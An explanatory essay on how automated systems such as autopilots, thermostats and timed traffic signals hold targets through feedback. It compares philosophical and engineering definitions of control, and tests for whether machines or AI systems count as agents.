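# Gradual Delegation of Control to Automated Systems, and Whether Machines Can Control Without Agency

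## The question, and how a machine holds a course

An airliner in cruise flies for hours on autopilot, a device that moves the control surfaces to hold the height and heading the pilots have entered. The pilots watch the instruments and talk to air traffic control. When a gust lifts the nose, the autopilot brings it back down, though hardly anyone thinks the autopilot wants to be at 35,000 feet. People have given machines many such tasks, usually a piece at a time, including keeping a room warm, holding a car's speed and timing traffic signals. Each time, people seem to give up some control, and it is not obvious where that control goes.

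Who is in control of the airliner? The autopilot moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down. The pilots chose the height and can switch the autopilot off. An air traffic controller assigned them that height, and years earlier engineers wrote the rule that turns an error in height into a movement of the elevator. Each of them is in control in some sense, and which sense matters depends on what one is asking.

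The question may be whether the machine itself controls anything. As a working definition, to control something is to reliably bring it to a target state and keep it there despite disturbances, though there are several rival definitions. An autopilot seems to do that, but one may doubt whether something without a will can really control anything. The word "will" combines several notions. Agency is the capacity to act for goals of one's own, though accounts differ on how much this requires. An intention is a state that represents a plan and moves its holder to carry it out. Sentience is the capacity to feel, which is separate from the capacity to pursue goals.

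The question may instead be whether fewer people are gaining more of the control. In its rules for busy cruising altitudes, the US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA (2012), lets a manufacturer's aircraft qualify as a group if they share a design and if their altitude-keeping units have the same part number or perform equivalently. Each aircraft in the group has its own pilots, but one engineering decision affects them all. Whether that concentrates control depends on how many outcomes are tied to how few designs and people, which one can assess without first settling whether autopilots have wills.

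Danger, the likelihood and severity of harm, is also distinct from control. The FAA (2022) describes an incident that US accident investigators took up in 1991. The crew of an airliner cruising at about 31,000 feet noticed failure lights for the navigation system, checked the other instruments and found the aircraft in a steep bank to the right. It lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached the speed of sound before they recovered it. Control had failed badly, but nobody was hurt. An aircraft can also be under excellent control while heading into danger. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter for pilots, notes that an autopilot in heading mode will hold the selected heading until the fuel runs out.

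### The feedback loop

An altitude-hold autopilot repeats a simple cycle of sensing the altitude, comparing it with the target and correcting any difference. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop. *Feedback Systems*, a control-engineering textbook, describes the principle as basing each correction on the difference between desired and actual performance (Åström and Murray, 2006).

The cycle begins with a sensor that measures the pressure of the outside air. Pressure falls with height, so the instruments can convert it into an altitude. The FAA's *Interim Guidance 91-RVSM* (1994) defines an automatic altitude control system as one that controls the aircraft to a referenced pressure altitude. Strictly speaking, the machine holds a pressure. If the weather changes along the route so that the same pressure lies a little lower, the aircraft will descend with it and its altitude reading will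 not change. A loop can hold only what its sensor measures, which may differ slightly from what its users intend.

The set point is the target value that the controller acts to hold. Garmin's *Altitude Hold Mode (ALT)* (2026), from the manual for a current system, describes two ways to set it. The pilot can press the altitude button, which makes the aircraft's current altitude, rounded to the nearest 10 feet, the set point. The pilot can also select another altitude and have the aircraft climb or descend to it. Once the aircraft is within 50 feet of the selected altitude, that altitude becomes the set point and the hold begins.

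The controller then subtracts the reading from the set point to get the error, which determines the correction. Avionics News (2022), a trade magazine, describes the electrical version for an aircraft whose nose has pitched too high. The misalignment produces an error voltage, which an amplifier raises until it can drive a servo, the motor that pulls the control cable. The elevator deflects, and the aircraft rotates nose-down until the error voltage disappears. By then the sensor is supplying new readings, which reflect both the last correction and any effect of the air since.

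How large should each correction be? The crudest answer is to apply full correction whenever there is any error at all, roughly as a simple household thermostat does with the heating. Åström and Murray point out that this usually makes the controlled quantity swing back and forth around its target, because a tiny error triggers the same response as a large one. The proportional rule avoids the overreaction:

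**correction = gain × error**

The gain is a fixed number that determines how strongly the controller responds to each unit of error. Suppose the set point is 35,000 feet and a downdraft has left the aircraft at 34,900. Let the correction be a rate of climb, let the gain be 5 feet per minute for every foot of error, and let the controller take a reading every six seconds, a tenth of a minute. (The numbers are for illustration. A real autopilot takes readings far more often, and a real aircraft needs time to settle into a climb.)

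| Reading | Height (ft) | Error (ft) | Correction: 5 × error (ft/min) | Gain in height before the next reading (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,900 | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| 2 | 34,950 | 50 | 250 | 25 |
| 3 | 34,975 | 25 | 125 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 34,987.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 6.25 |

The error halves each time, so the aircraft approaches its target height quickly at first and then gently. In general, each new error equals the old one multiplied by (1 − gain × interval), which here is 1 − 5 × 0.1, or one half. A controller can do harm if its gain is too high. With a gain of 20 the multiplier is −1, so the aircraft climbs 200 feet when it needed 100, ends up 100 feet too high, drops 200, and repeats the cycle indefinitely. With a gain of 25 the multiplier is −1.5, and every swing is 50% larger than the one before. Engineers call this instability, and Åström and Murray rank it first among the drawbacks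 of feedback. The gain therefore has to be high enough to correct errors effectively but low enough to avoid these swings.

Proportional control also has a less obvious fault, which is that it cannot fully correct for a steady disturbance. Suppose the air sinks steadily at 100 feet per minute. To stay level, the aircraft needs a constant upward correction of 100 feet per minute, and the proportional rule supplies that only when the aircraft is 20 feet too low (5 × 20 = 100). So the aircraft flies level, 20 feet too low, for as long as the sinking air lasts. The usual remedy is to add a second term that accumulates the error over time, so that even a small error builds up a growing correction if it persists. A third term responds to how fast the error is changing and corrects for where it is heading. Together the three terms make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Åström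 and Murray report that controllers of this family, many of them without the third term, solve more than 95 percent of industrial control problems.

Aviation rules give an idea of how well this works in practice. Between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where air traffic control may stack aircraft only 1,000 feet apart, the FAA requires at least one automatic system that keeps the aircraft within 65 feet of its altitude in smooth, level flight (130 feet for some older types). It also requires two independent altitude-measuring systems and an alert that goes off when the displayed altitude differs from the selected one by 200 feet (300 in older types). Under the FAA's *Authorization of Aircraft and Operators for Flight in Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum* (2019), pilots whose automatic altitude control fails tell air traffic control and normally ask to leave that airspace, while controllers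 double the vertical spacing or separate the aircraft horizontally. The pilots can still fly by hand, but the 1,000-foot spacing is based on automatic altitude control.

An autopilot's control loop opposes a pilot's push on the controls just as it opposes a gust, because both move the aircraft off its set point. This surprises people who meet it in a cockpit, and it would be natural to describe the machine as fighting the pilot. The FAA tells pilots not to "help" a working autopilot by pushing on the controls. With altitude hold on, many autopilots respond to pressure on the pitch control by adjusting the trim, the setting that keeps the elevator in position without effort, in the opposite direction. According to the FAA, interference with a working autopilot has ended in total loss of control and a crash in more than a few cases.

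### A device with no loop

A traffic signal on a fixed timer does not sense traffic, so it has no error to act on. Suppose the timer gives a main road 40 seconds of green in each cycle, enough for 20 cars. On a quiet night, it holds drivers on the side street at a red light while the main road is empty. After a football match, 25 cars arrive on the main road in each cycle, five more than the green can clear. Twelve cycles later, 60 cars are waiting, and the green still lasts 40 seconds.

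Engineers call such an arrangement open-loop. In a closed loop, the output returns to the controller and affects what it does next. Åström and Murray describe an open loop as one in which that connection is cut. Without the connection, a device can act correctly only in conditions its designers predicted. One could make an open-loop autopilot by clamping the elevator at the angle that gives level flight in still air. It would work well enough until the first gust, but even in still air the aircraft would start to climb as it burned fuel and grew lighter.

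Feedback removes much of the need for prediction. Åström and Murray plot how a car responds to a command for a new speed when its mass is 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 kilograms. The controller adjusts the fuel according to the present speed error and its accumulated total, and it has no information about the car's mass. In all three cases the speed reaches the new target within about five seconds. If the gas pedal were instead fixed at a position chosen for the lightest car, the heaviest would lag far behind for much longer.

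### Regulation and goal-setting

None of these loops sets its own target. Regulation is holding a variable at a set point that someone or something else has fixed, and goal-setting is choosing or changing the targets that regulation serves. In the airliner, pilots use knobs and buttons to specify what the FAA calls "goals", and the autopilot works out the control movements and carries them out. The pilot's role has become "managerial", and the training chapter requires pilots to stay vigilant and be ready to fly by hand.

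A regulator works the same way whether its target is good or bad. The FAA warns that if a pilot commands a rate of climb beyond what the engines can support, the aircraft will fly itself into a stall, in which the wing no longer produces enough lift. The autopilot is only regulating to the climb rate it was given, and the mistake was in choosing that rate.

The two levels can form a chain. *Extended Control Systems*, by the philosopher Hunter Gentry (2020), describes a sports photographer using autofocus. The autofocus moves the lens into position, and the photographer controls the autofocus by switching it on and aiming the camera. Engineers call arrangements like this supervisory control, a term Gentry takes from Thomas Sheridan. In such a system, a person instructs a computer and gets information back from it, while the computer itself adjusts the process using feedback from it.

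The person supervising the machine also runs a feedback loop. Pilots compare what the instruments show with what they want and step in when the two diverge. "Human action is a feedback action", wrote the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He concluded that being able to stop a machine is not enough without the information that would show it needs stopping. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because the brain receives no information about the body's position. The airliner crew in the 1991 case had an outer loop of this kind, but for a time it was not working. They discovered the bank only after some warning lights had prompted them to recheck their instruments.

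The line between regulation and goal-setting also depends on which control loop one considers. When an autopilot's altitude loop turns a height error into a target for the pitch of the nose, it sets a goal for the loop that holds that pitch. Åström and Murray observe that control systems were also taking over higher-level choices once made by human operators, such as which operating mode a vehicle should be in. Their example is Alice, a driverless van that a Caltech team built for a US government desert race. Its software mapped the terrain using cameras and laser range finders, estimated how fast the van could travel over each part of it, and computed a path, which a separate program then steered the van along. In testing, Alice covered more than 500 kilometers of the Mojave Desert. No person chose its path from moment to moment, but people had chosen the desert, the race and the standard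 for comparing paths.

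## What control is

Two people can agree on everything Alice's software did in the desert and still disagree about whether it controlled the van, because they mean different things by control. The definitions used by engineers, philosophers and writers on AI risk all cover a pilot steering through a gust, but they differ on whether a traffic signal on a timer, or even a thermostat, controls anything.

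### Making an output behave as desired

In engineering, the aim of a control system is to make some output behave in a desired way by manipulating some input, according to a textbook by Doyle and colleagues quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). With altitude hold, the output is the aircraft's altitude and the input is the elevator angle. The definition covers a great many devices because it doesn't specify how the controller picks the input or whose desire counts.

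Some control systems have no feedback. *Traffic Control*, a guide from the World Road Association (PIARC), classes fixed-timer signals as "open-loop control", with timings that engineers prepare from historical traffic counts.

A little algebra gives an idea of what a controller loses by leaving the loop open. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, compares two cruise controls on a simplified car. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill grade takes away 5 mph:

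**speed = 10 × throttle − 5 × grade**

The open-loop controller sets the throttle to a tenth of the desired speed. For 65 mph that is 6.5 degrees, which is exactly right on a level road and leaves the car 5 mph too slow on a 1% hill. The feedback controller sets the throttle to 10 times the difference between the desired and actual speeds. Putting that into the first equation and solving for the speed gives

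**speed = (100 × desired speed − 5 × grade) ÷ 101**

The hill now slows the car by about 0.05 mph instead of 5. The drawback is a small constant error on level road, where the car does 64.4 mph instead of 65. Suppose the engine then wears, so that each degree of throttle adds only 9 mph. On a level road, the open-loop car drops to 58.5 mph, while the feedback car loses less than a tenth of a mile per hour. Engineers would call both arrangements control, but the feedback arrangement is much better.

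Whether a fixed-timer signal controls anything also depends on which output one has in mind. It brings its lamps to the scheduled color every time. The queue is another matter. The signal affects it without sensing it, and will usually keep it short if the engineers predicted the traffic well. (If the engineers recount the traffic every year and rewrite the timings, there is a feedback loop after all. It runs through their office and takes a year to go round.)

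### Causing and controlling

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, holds that causing something is not the same as controlling it, using ballistic trajectories and remote control as examples. A shooter can correct a rifle's aim until the moment of firing, but after that the bullet's path depends on its launch, gravity and the air. If a crosswind carries the bullet a foot to the left, the shooter has still caused the hole in the fence but could not steer the bullet back. Someone flying a model aircraft by radio can see the wind push it to the left and move the stick to bring it back. If the radio link fails, the flyer's last command may go on affecting the flight, but the flyer has lost control.

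On this view, a controller must be able to change what happens in response to how things are going. Dennett is writing about free will, which he describes as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, and he holds that this ability does not depend on whether the world is deterministic. The distinction between causing and controlling matters for free will because, if they were the same, the distant past would control everyone in a deterministic world.

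A river shapes its valley on a huge scale but does not control the valley's shape, because it has no target. No depth or shape of valley serves as a standard for the water's next movement. The river can still look like a controller because it partly undoes disturbances. When a landslide blocks the channel, the water backs up, spills over the debris and cuts a way through, often close to the old course. A marble in a bowl also has no target, though it rolls back when pushed up the side. An autopilot does have a target, a set point that a pilot can change from 35,000 to 37,000 feet while the rest of the machine stays as it was. To change where the marble comes to rest, one has to move or reshape the bowl.

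### Control as a success rate

An effect may match its target only by luck. In *The Contours of Control*, the philosopher Joshua Shepherd describes a hopeless batter called Frankie, who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings clumsily and hits one. Frankie's intention caused exactly what he intended, but Shepherd denies that he exercised control, because he was not ready for even slightly different circumstances, such as a pitch an inch higher or one mile per hour faster.

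Shepherd therefore measures control by repeatability. A person's degree of control with respect to an intention is the rate at which they succeed in carrying it out when the intention stays fixed and the circumstances vary. In his example, a dart player named Bill throws for the bullseye in 100 different circumstances and hits it 11 times, so his degree of control is 0.11. He lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so looser standards of success give him 0.46 and 0.82. Bill's control over his darts has no single value, and Shepherd doubts that everyday talk of one player having "more control" refers to anything precise.

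The figure also depends on which circumstances one counts. Shepherd wants enough of them for robust statistics, and he wants the person's abilities to stay fixed in some principled way. He separates narrow control, measured by varying only the person's own state, from wide control, measured by varying the surroundings. An amateur darts player may do well at his own pub with his own darts and much worse elsewhere, while a professional does well almost anywhere. Shepherd treats circumstances with fears or competing desires separately, as when a basketball player who makes 91% of his free throws misses with the game at stake and the crowd screaming. An autopilot has no fears or competing desires, but one can still vary its surroundings (the gusts) separately from its own condition (a worn servo, a noisy sensor).

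Having control is different from exercising it on a particular occasion. Shepherd counts a success as an exercise of control only if it comes about in the way that normally produces that person's successes. A golfer whose ball reaches the middle of the fairway by bouncing off a tree did not exercise control on that shot, however good the golfer usually is. By the same reasoning, altitude hold is not exercising control if it has failed and an updraft happens to carry the aircraft back to 35,000 feet.

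Darts, free throws and home runs are all ballistic, like the bullet. Bill cannot correct the dart once it has left his hand, yet by Shepherd's measure he still has some control over where it lands. The two views are easier to reconcile when we consider the timing of disturbances. Most of what spoils a dart throw happens before the release, while Bill can still adjust his arm, and the air in a pub is fairly still. In a gale the same throw would score badly, and doing much better would require correcting the dart in flight. So Shepherd's measure does not require feedback during the flight, but a high score usually does when disturbances are late and unpredictable.

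The same calculation works without a person if an autopilot's set point replaces Bill's intention. Suppose success means that the aircraft stays within 65 feet of 35,000 feet for ten minutes. To use illustrative numbers, altitude hold might succeed in 970 of 1,000 different gust conditions, while an elevator locked at the angle for level flight in still air might succeed in 120. Some of those 120 successes would come from gusts too weak to matter and others from gusts that happened to cancel out, so the locked elevator's case is similar to Frankie's. The difference of 850 successes is a rough estimate of what the feedback loop contributes.

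The replacement assumes that a set point can serve as an intention. In Shepherd's account, an intention helps cause the behavior and contains the plan that defines success. A set point does both in a limited way, since it defines success with a single number from which the controller computes each correction. The locked elevator has no set point. The figure of 35,000 feet exists only in the mind of whoever clamped the elevator, so 0.12 measures how well clamping serves that person. The replacement also assumes that being switched on can substitute for trying. One version of Shepherd's measure refers to a goal instead of an intention, but it still counts only cases in which the agent tries to achieve the goal.

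Shepherd's own account is about agents. He starts from the claim that anything unable to exercise control is not an agent. This makes control necessary for agency but leaves open whether agency is necessary for control. The answer depends largely on how demanding a notion of agency one uses. Dennett (2018), in *Autonomy, Language, and Consciousness*, credits even bacteria, oak trees and ants with a simple form of self-control, which requires sensitivity to their surroundings but nothing like consciousness.

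### Setting goals as well as reaching them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. They shorten this to setting and getting goals. By this definition, a device could succeed in all 1,000 conditions and still not be in control. Chin and colleagues wanted a definition wide enough for a schoolteacher or a political party, which both lack the physical means of intervention that engineers have in mind. They also thought that existing definitions had too little to do with why anyone wants the outcome.

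Chin and colleagues separate the entity, which sets a goal, from the system, which the entity uses to reach it. In one of their examples, a heating system with a thermostat keeps an office within 2°C of 20°C. The person who chose 20°C is the entity. The thermostat sets no goals, so it is not in control of anything. An entity can also be a company or a research community. They would also count an AI system as an entity if it showed enough goal-directed behavior, whether or not it was conscious.

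Their conditions on goals rule out control over traveling faster than light, which is impossible, and over winning a fair lottery, which nobody can do reliably. The conditions also rule out human control over the sunrise. People want the sun to rise and it always does, but it would rise whatever they did. Shepherd's measure excludes the sunrise for a different reason, which is that he counts a success only if the intention helps to cause it.

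Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. That seems sensible for a goal such as making good art, but it also means people can gain control by lowering their standards. A pilot who will accept any altitude between 20,000 and 40,000 feet can be in control with far worse equipment than a pilot who needs 35,000. Stating a tolerance and a success rate, as Shepherd does for Bill's darts, at least makes such a change explicit.

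On their account, an entity must meet four requirements to be in control. First, it must be able to set goals and replace them when they fail. If bad weather closes a road, for example, a delivery company has to reroute the goods, accept a delay or cancel the delivery. Second, it needs a working control loop, which they divide into sensing, decision-making and intervention. Third, it needs requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to handle the situations it faces. Fourth, its sub-goals must serve its larger goals.

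Requisite variety means having enough different responses to meet the disturbances that can occur. The principle comes from a 1956 book by W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. If six disturbances can occur and each requires its own distinct response, a regulator with two responses can deal with at most two of them, however good its sensors are.

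Variety has several dimensions. One is size. As the Pearson chapter notes, a furnace must be able to produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day. Suppose a house loses 300 watts for each degree Celsius of difference between inside and outside. Keeping the house at 20°C when it is −20°C outside takes 12,000 watts. A 10,000-watt furnace running continuously would heat it to only about 13°C, and a better thermostat would not help. Another is time. Chin and colleagues mention a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year, which would be useless with any furnace.

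They also distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. If someone caps the same furnace at 6,000 watts to save fuel, it can keep the house at 20°C only while the temperature outside is at or above freezing. The cap leaves the furnace's intrinsic variety unchanged but reduces its effective variety, which is what has to match the disturbances.

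A failure best illustrates the requirement about sub-goals. The Pearson chapter retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap. They got out just before the explosion. The worker had a target, a feedback loop and an effective way to change the reading. But the reading mattered only as a guide to the batch's temperature, and once the worker cooled the thermometer, it no longer showed that temperature.

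The accounts give different verdicts on the river, the thermostat, the timer and the sunrise:

| Case | Engineering definition | Dennett's distinction | Shepherd's measure, with set points allowed | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River and its valley | No control: no desired output | Causes only | No score: no target | No control: sets no goals |
| Thermostat and room temperature | Control | Can correct as it goes | High score in ordinary weather | The user is in control, the thermostat is not |
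| Fixed timer and the queue | Open-loop control | Cannot correct as it goes | Low score if traffic varies a lot | The engineers are in control if queues stay reliably short |
| People who want the sunrise | No control: no input that matters | Neither cause nor control it | No score: the wish causes nothing | No control: a foregone conclusion |

The working definition requires only that a target be reliably reached and held, so the thermostat controls the room's temperature, but the fixed timer does not control the queue unless the traffic is very predictable. This differs from Chin and colleagues' view, though the disagreement is partly about words. They deny that the thermostat sets goals, which nobody claims it does. Using "control" for regulation too has some advantage, because we can then say that the thermostat controls the temperature while the householder controls the setting, and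 ask separately what happens to each kind of control when a person hands over a task.

### Influence, power and authority

Many things affect an outcome without controlling it. The AI Alignment Forum writer tsvibt (2022) imagines someone who turns a thermostat up to 90°F and also switches on a window air conditioner. The room still gets hot, but the furnace has to work harder. In tsvibt's terms, the air conditioner has some "control amplitude" because it causes this extra work, but it has very little ability to change the temperature. One could say that the air conditioner influences the temperature while the heating system controls it. If the heating system corrected errors as strongly as the textbook cruise control, an air conditioner that could cool the room by 10 degrees on its own would cool it by only about a tenth of a degree.

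The same notes point out that control is not conserved. When two people throw rocks at a window at the same moment, both cause it to break, and they don't divide a fixed amount of causation between them. Similarly, a machine may work only if every part of it works. One party can therefore lose control without another gaining it.

Power, the ability to produce large effects, is also different from control. An autopilot with too high a gain has large effects on the altitude but controls it badly. A thermostat controls temperature with almost no power of its own, since it only switches a furnace on and off. But there has to be enough power somewhere in the system, or it will lack requisite variety. Power can also affect which goals are worth setting. Chin and colleagues observe that as people get richer, they can plausibly pursue a wider range of goals.

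Formal authority is a right to give orders or make decisions. Some military writers define control this way, and Chin and colleagues quote one definition of it as the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organizations. Authority often helps a person to gain control, but it does not guarantee it. The crew of the airliner that rolled into a steep bank in the 1991 case had authority over the aircraft the whole time, but for part of that time they were not controlling it. An autopilot in smooth cruise controls the altitude without having authority over anyone. Chin and colleagues also quote a management textbook that defines control as the process by which managers ensure that the people they supervise carry out the intended strategies. This definition is closer to the engineers' meaning, because managers have ensured something only if it happens.

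### Whether anyone can control a society

Some social theorists doubt that anyone controls a society in any of these senses. Chin and colleagues take up an argument by Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that political systems behave more like turbulent ecologies than machines. On this view, a social system continually reproduces itself through its own internal processes. Outsiders can perturb it but not instruct it, and its internal workings determine how it responds. Watson and Brezovec regard control as a fantasy that is now collapsing, and they recommend "attunement", meaning interventions that fit the system's own logic.

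Chin and colleagues agree that rigid command often fails, but they reply that attunement involves much the same activities as control. Both involve observing how a system operates, shaping the conditions it operates in, and adjusting. For example, a delivery company sets the routes and may offer a bonus for reaching a delivery target, but the drivers decide how to drive. If the parcels reliably arrive on time, the company controls their delivery without controlling each turn of the wheel. Chin and colleagues add that people who give up the notion of control lose a way to distinguish those who can steer a system toward their goals from those who cannot.

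This seems right about the word "control". Even a furnace only perturbs a house, and the walls and windows determine how the heat affects it. But part of the objection still holds because people, unlike air, often change their behavior when they learn that someone is trying to control it. Drivers might meet the target for the bonus by leaving parcels at the wrong doors. Voters might turn against a policy because they resent the attempt to steer them. These reactions create new disturbances that may be harder to predict than the old ones, so a method that worked last year may not work again. How far anyone controls a social system therefore has to be measured case by case, and the success rate may often be low.

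## What agency, intention and sentience are

The driver who leaves parcels at the wrong doors has the goal of earning the bonus. The driver probably also has a plan for the afternoon and feels uneasy about being caught. Agency, intention and sentience usually come together in people, but a machine with one of them may not have the others.

Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a tension between how AI researchers and philosophers use the word "agent". AI researchers often apply it to systems without presupposing that those systems have any subjective life, while philosophers usually require more of an agent.

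### Goals, plans and feelings

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, look for persistence and plasticity in goal-directed behavior. Persistence is a tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity is a tendency to find that course from many starting points. A dung beetle carrying its ball away from the pile shows both. It keeps its line over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand, guided by polarized light in the sky. When researchers fit beetles with small shields that block the view overhead, the beetles can't get away from the pile. A stored list of muscle movements would be open-loop control and would fail at the first bump. So behavior can be strongly goal-directed without a plan of the route. The bacterium *E. coli*, a single cell that swims toward food, is an even simpler example.

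By this standard even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, but Babcock and McShea don't count it as an agent because gravity directs it from outside. They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach, one carried by a rip current and the other swimming out to escape the noise of some children. Only the second swimmer's own wants direct the movement. On their account, agency is direction from within, and it comes in degrees.

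An intention also requires a plan, which the bacterium does not have. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who defines a desire as a preference for some state of affairs and an intention as a commitment to a course of action, which narrows later choices. Someone who would like a quiet weekend may do nothing about it, but someone who intends to catch the 8:10 train on Saturday sets an alarm and turns down an invitation to breakfast.

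Planning doesn't obviously require feeling. Alice, the driverless van in the desert race, computed a path and steered along it, and we can explain both steps without supposing that the van felt anything. Even people can respond to visual information without being aware of seeing it, as patients with a form of blindsight do (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025, *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*). Feeling can also occur without planning, as when a cramp in the night hurts before the sleeper has formed any plan to stretch the leg.

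*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) defines agency without mentioning consciousness, so the definition allows for a being that has full agency but feels nothing. Dung leaves open whether such a being could exist.

### The agent/device test

Dennett has long held that we can explain a thing either mechanically or as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and that each strategy works better for some things than for others. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. Describing something as a device means giving its input-output mapping, which states how it responds to each input. Describing it as an agent means giving the function it optimizes (roughly, its goal) and working out which action would best serve that goal.

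A falling stone is much better described as a device than as an agent. Newton's laws predict its parabola directly, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path has that shape. For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, the agent description is more useful. A mechanical description of its move-choosing network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a good deal. This is true even when the network runs without searching through future moves.

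The observer starts with a probability of one half for each description and updates it by Bayes' rule, which favors whichever description made the observed behavior more likely:

**P(agent, given the behavior) = P(agent) × P(behavior if agent) ÷ [P(agent) × P(behavior if agent) + P(device) × P(behavior if device)]**

Suppose the system is equally likely at first to be an agent or a device, and the behavior had a probability of 0.08 if the system is an agent and 0.02 if it is a device. The updated probability that the system is an agent is (0.5 × 0.08) ÷ (0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.04 ÷ 0.05 = 0.8. Both likelihoods are small because the system could have done many other things, but only their ratio affects the result when the starting probabilities are equal.

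Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Their devices chose each move from the previous move and the kind of cell ahead, which allows more than 100 trillion rules. Their agents each aimed for one of the balloons and usually took a best step toward it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored a device by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favored an agent by about 940 to 1. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon was still classed as an agent, though 36 would have been enough. After 100 random moves, the probability of a device was 0.92, although both descriptions predicted the moves poorly. A high probability therefore means only that one description predicted the moves better than the other.

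The verdict also depends on the observer's starting probability and on which kinds of agent the observer considers. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.1 for "agent" and sees the behavior in the worked example ends at about 0.31 instead of 0.8. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. An observer who considered only agents with a single fixed goal overwhelmingly favored the device description, but one who allowed for agents that occasionally change goals overwhelmingly favored the agent description for the same path. Similarly, a triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device, but the list of possible goals included none involving walls.

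This doesn't make the answer arbitrary, since two observers with the same starting probabilities and the same lists will get the same number. Dung also holds that the patterns that make attributing goals useful are objective features of behavior, even if one must adopt a certain stance to notice them.

### The adaptation test

A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe. Judged only by its behavior, it looks like an excellent optimizer of dryness. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise this case in *Discovering Agents* against the agent/device test, which looks only at actual behavior. They add that the test reveals little when a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, because every possible behavior is already short to describe.

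"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under this definition.

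They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that has enough trials to learn about the change will start choosing left. If the cheese stays usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, the mouse also does best by choosing left, away from where the cheese usually is. If it learns to do so, that is good evidence that its movements have a purpose.

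A further experiment can identify what the mouse's adjustments are for. Suppose its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply the same test to a thermostat by supposing that someone alters the heater to cool the room. With a set point of 20°C and the room at 18°C, the thermostat switches the heater on and keeps it on as the room gets colder. The falling temperature is evidence that the heater now works differently, but the thermostat's rule does not use that evidence, so the thermostat fails the test.

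The verdict changes if we count the thermostat's design process as part of the system. If the designers had known that the heater cooled the room, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. So the thermostat combined with its design process does adapt, and passes the test. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

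The larger system contains people, though, who would pass the test without any thermostat, so its success seems to reflect the designers and hardly the thermostat at all. Widening the system in the same way is more informative for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, because the program does the adapting, even if people chose the reward. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. They generally don't count the finished policy as an agent if it no longer changes.

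### Dimensions and minimum requirements

Both tests ask whether something is an agent, and one may doubt that the question has a single answer. Dung replaces it with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is seeking certain states in many situations and maintaining them when something disturbs them. In its minimal form even bacteria have it.
- Autonomy is acting without someone else's prompting and, at higher levels, relying on what one has learned more than on what a designer built in.
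- Efficacy is affecting the world without someone else having to carry out the action.
- Planning is making decisions that depend on one another over time, including steps that are useful only for what they make possible later.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons. Dung takes it to be enough for this that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them.

A system can score high on one dimension of agency and low on another. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* applies eight dimensions to a program that recommends videos. The program scores high on goal-directedness, because its training tailors everything it does to viewing time. It scores lower on autonomy, because it waits for a user, and very low on reflection and embodiment. Such a profile is more informative than a yes-or-no answer to whether the program is an agent,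 although Crook's scores are rough estimates.

Other writers set minimum requirements for agency. Ferreira lists five, all of which must be present at least in part: perception, intent, a weighing of what matters now, constraints on what the system may do, and feedback that revises the rest. The weighing is the unusual requirement. Ferreira calls it "affective" because it assigns importance, and does not claim that the system feels anything. For example, an assistant might receive a critical warning from its user's workplace, a burst of messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The warning would normally come first, but the messages would come first if they reported that the user's child was on the way to the hospital. No fixed ranking of message types would get both cases right.

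A thermostat does not meet this minimum. It senses, has a target and receives feedback, but it never weighs whether the temperature matters at the moment. The paper is theoretical, so this conclusion follows from Ferreira's definition of an agent, not from experiments.

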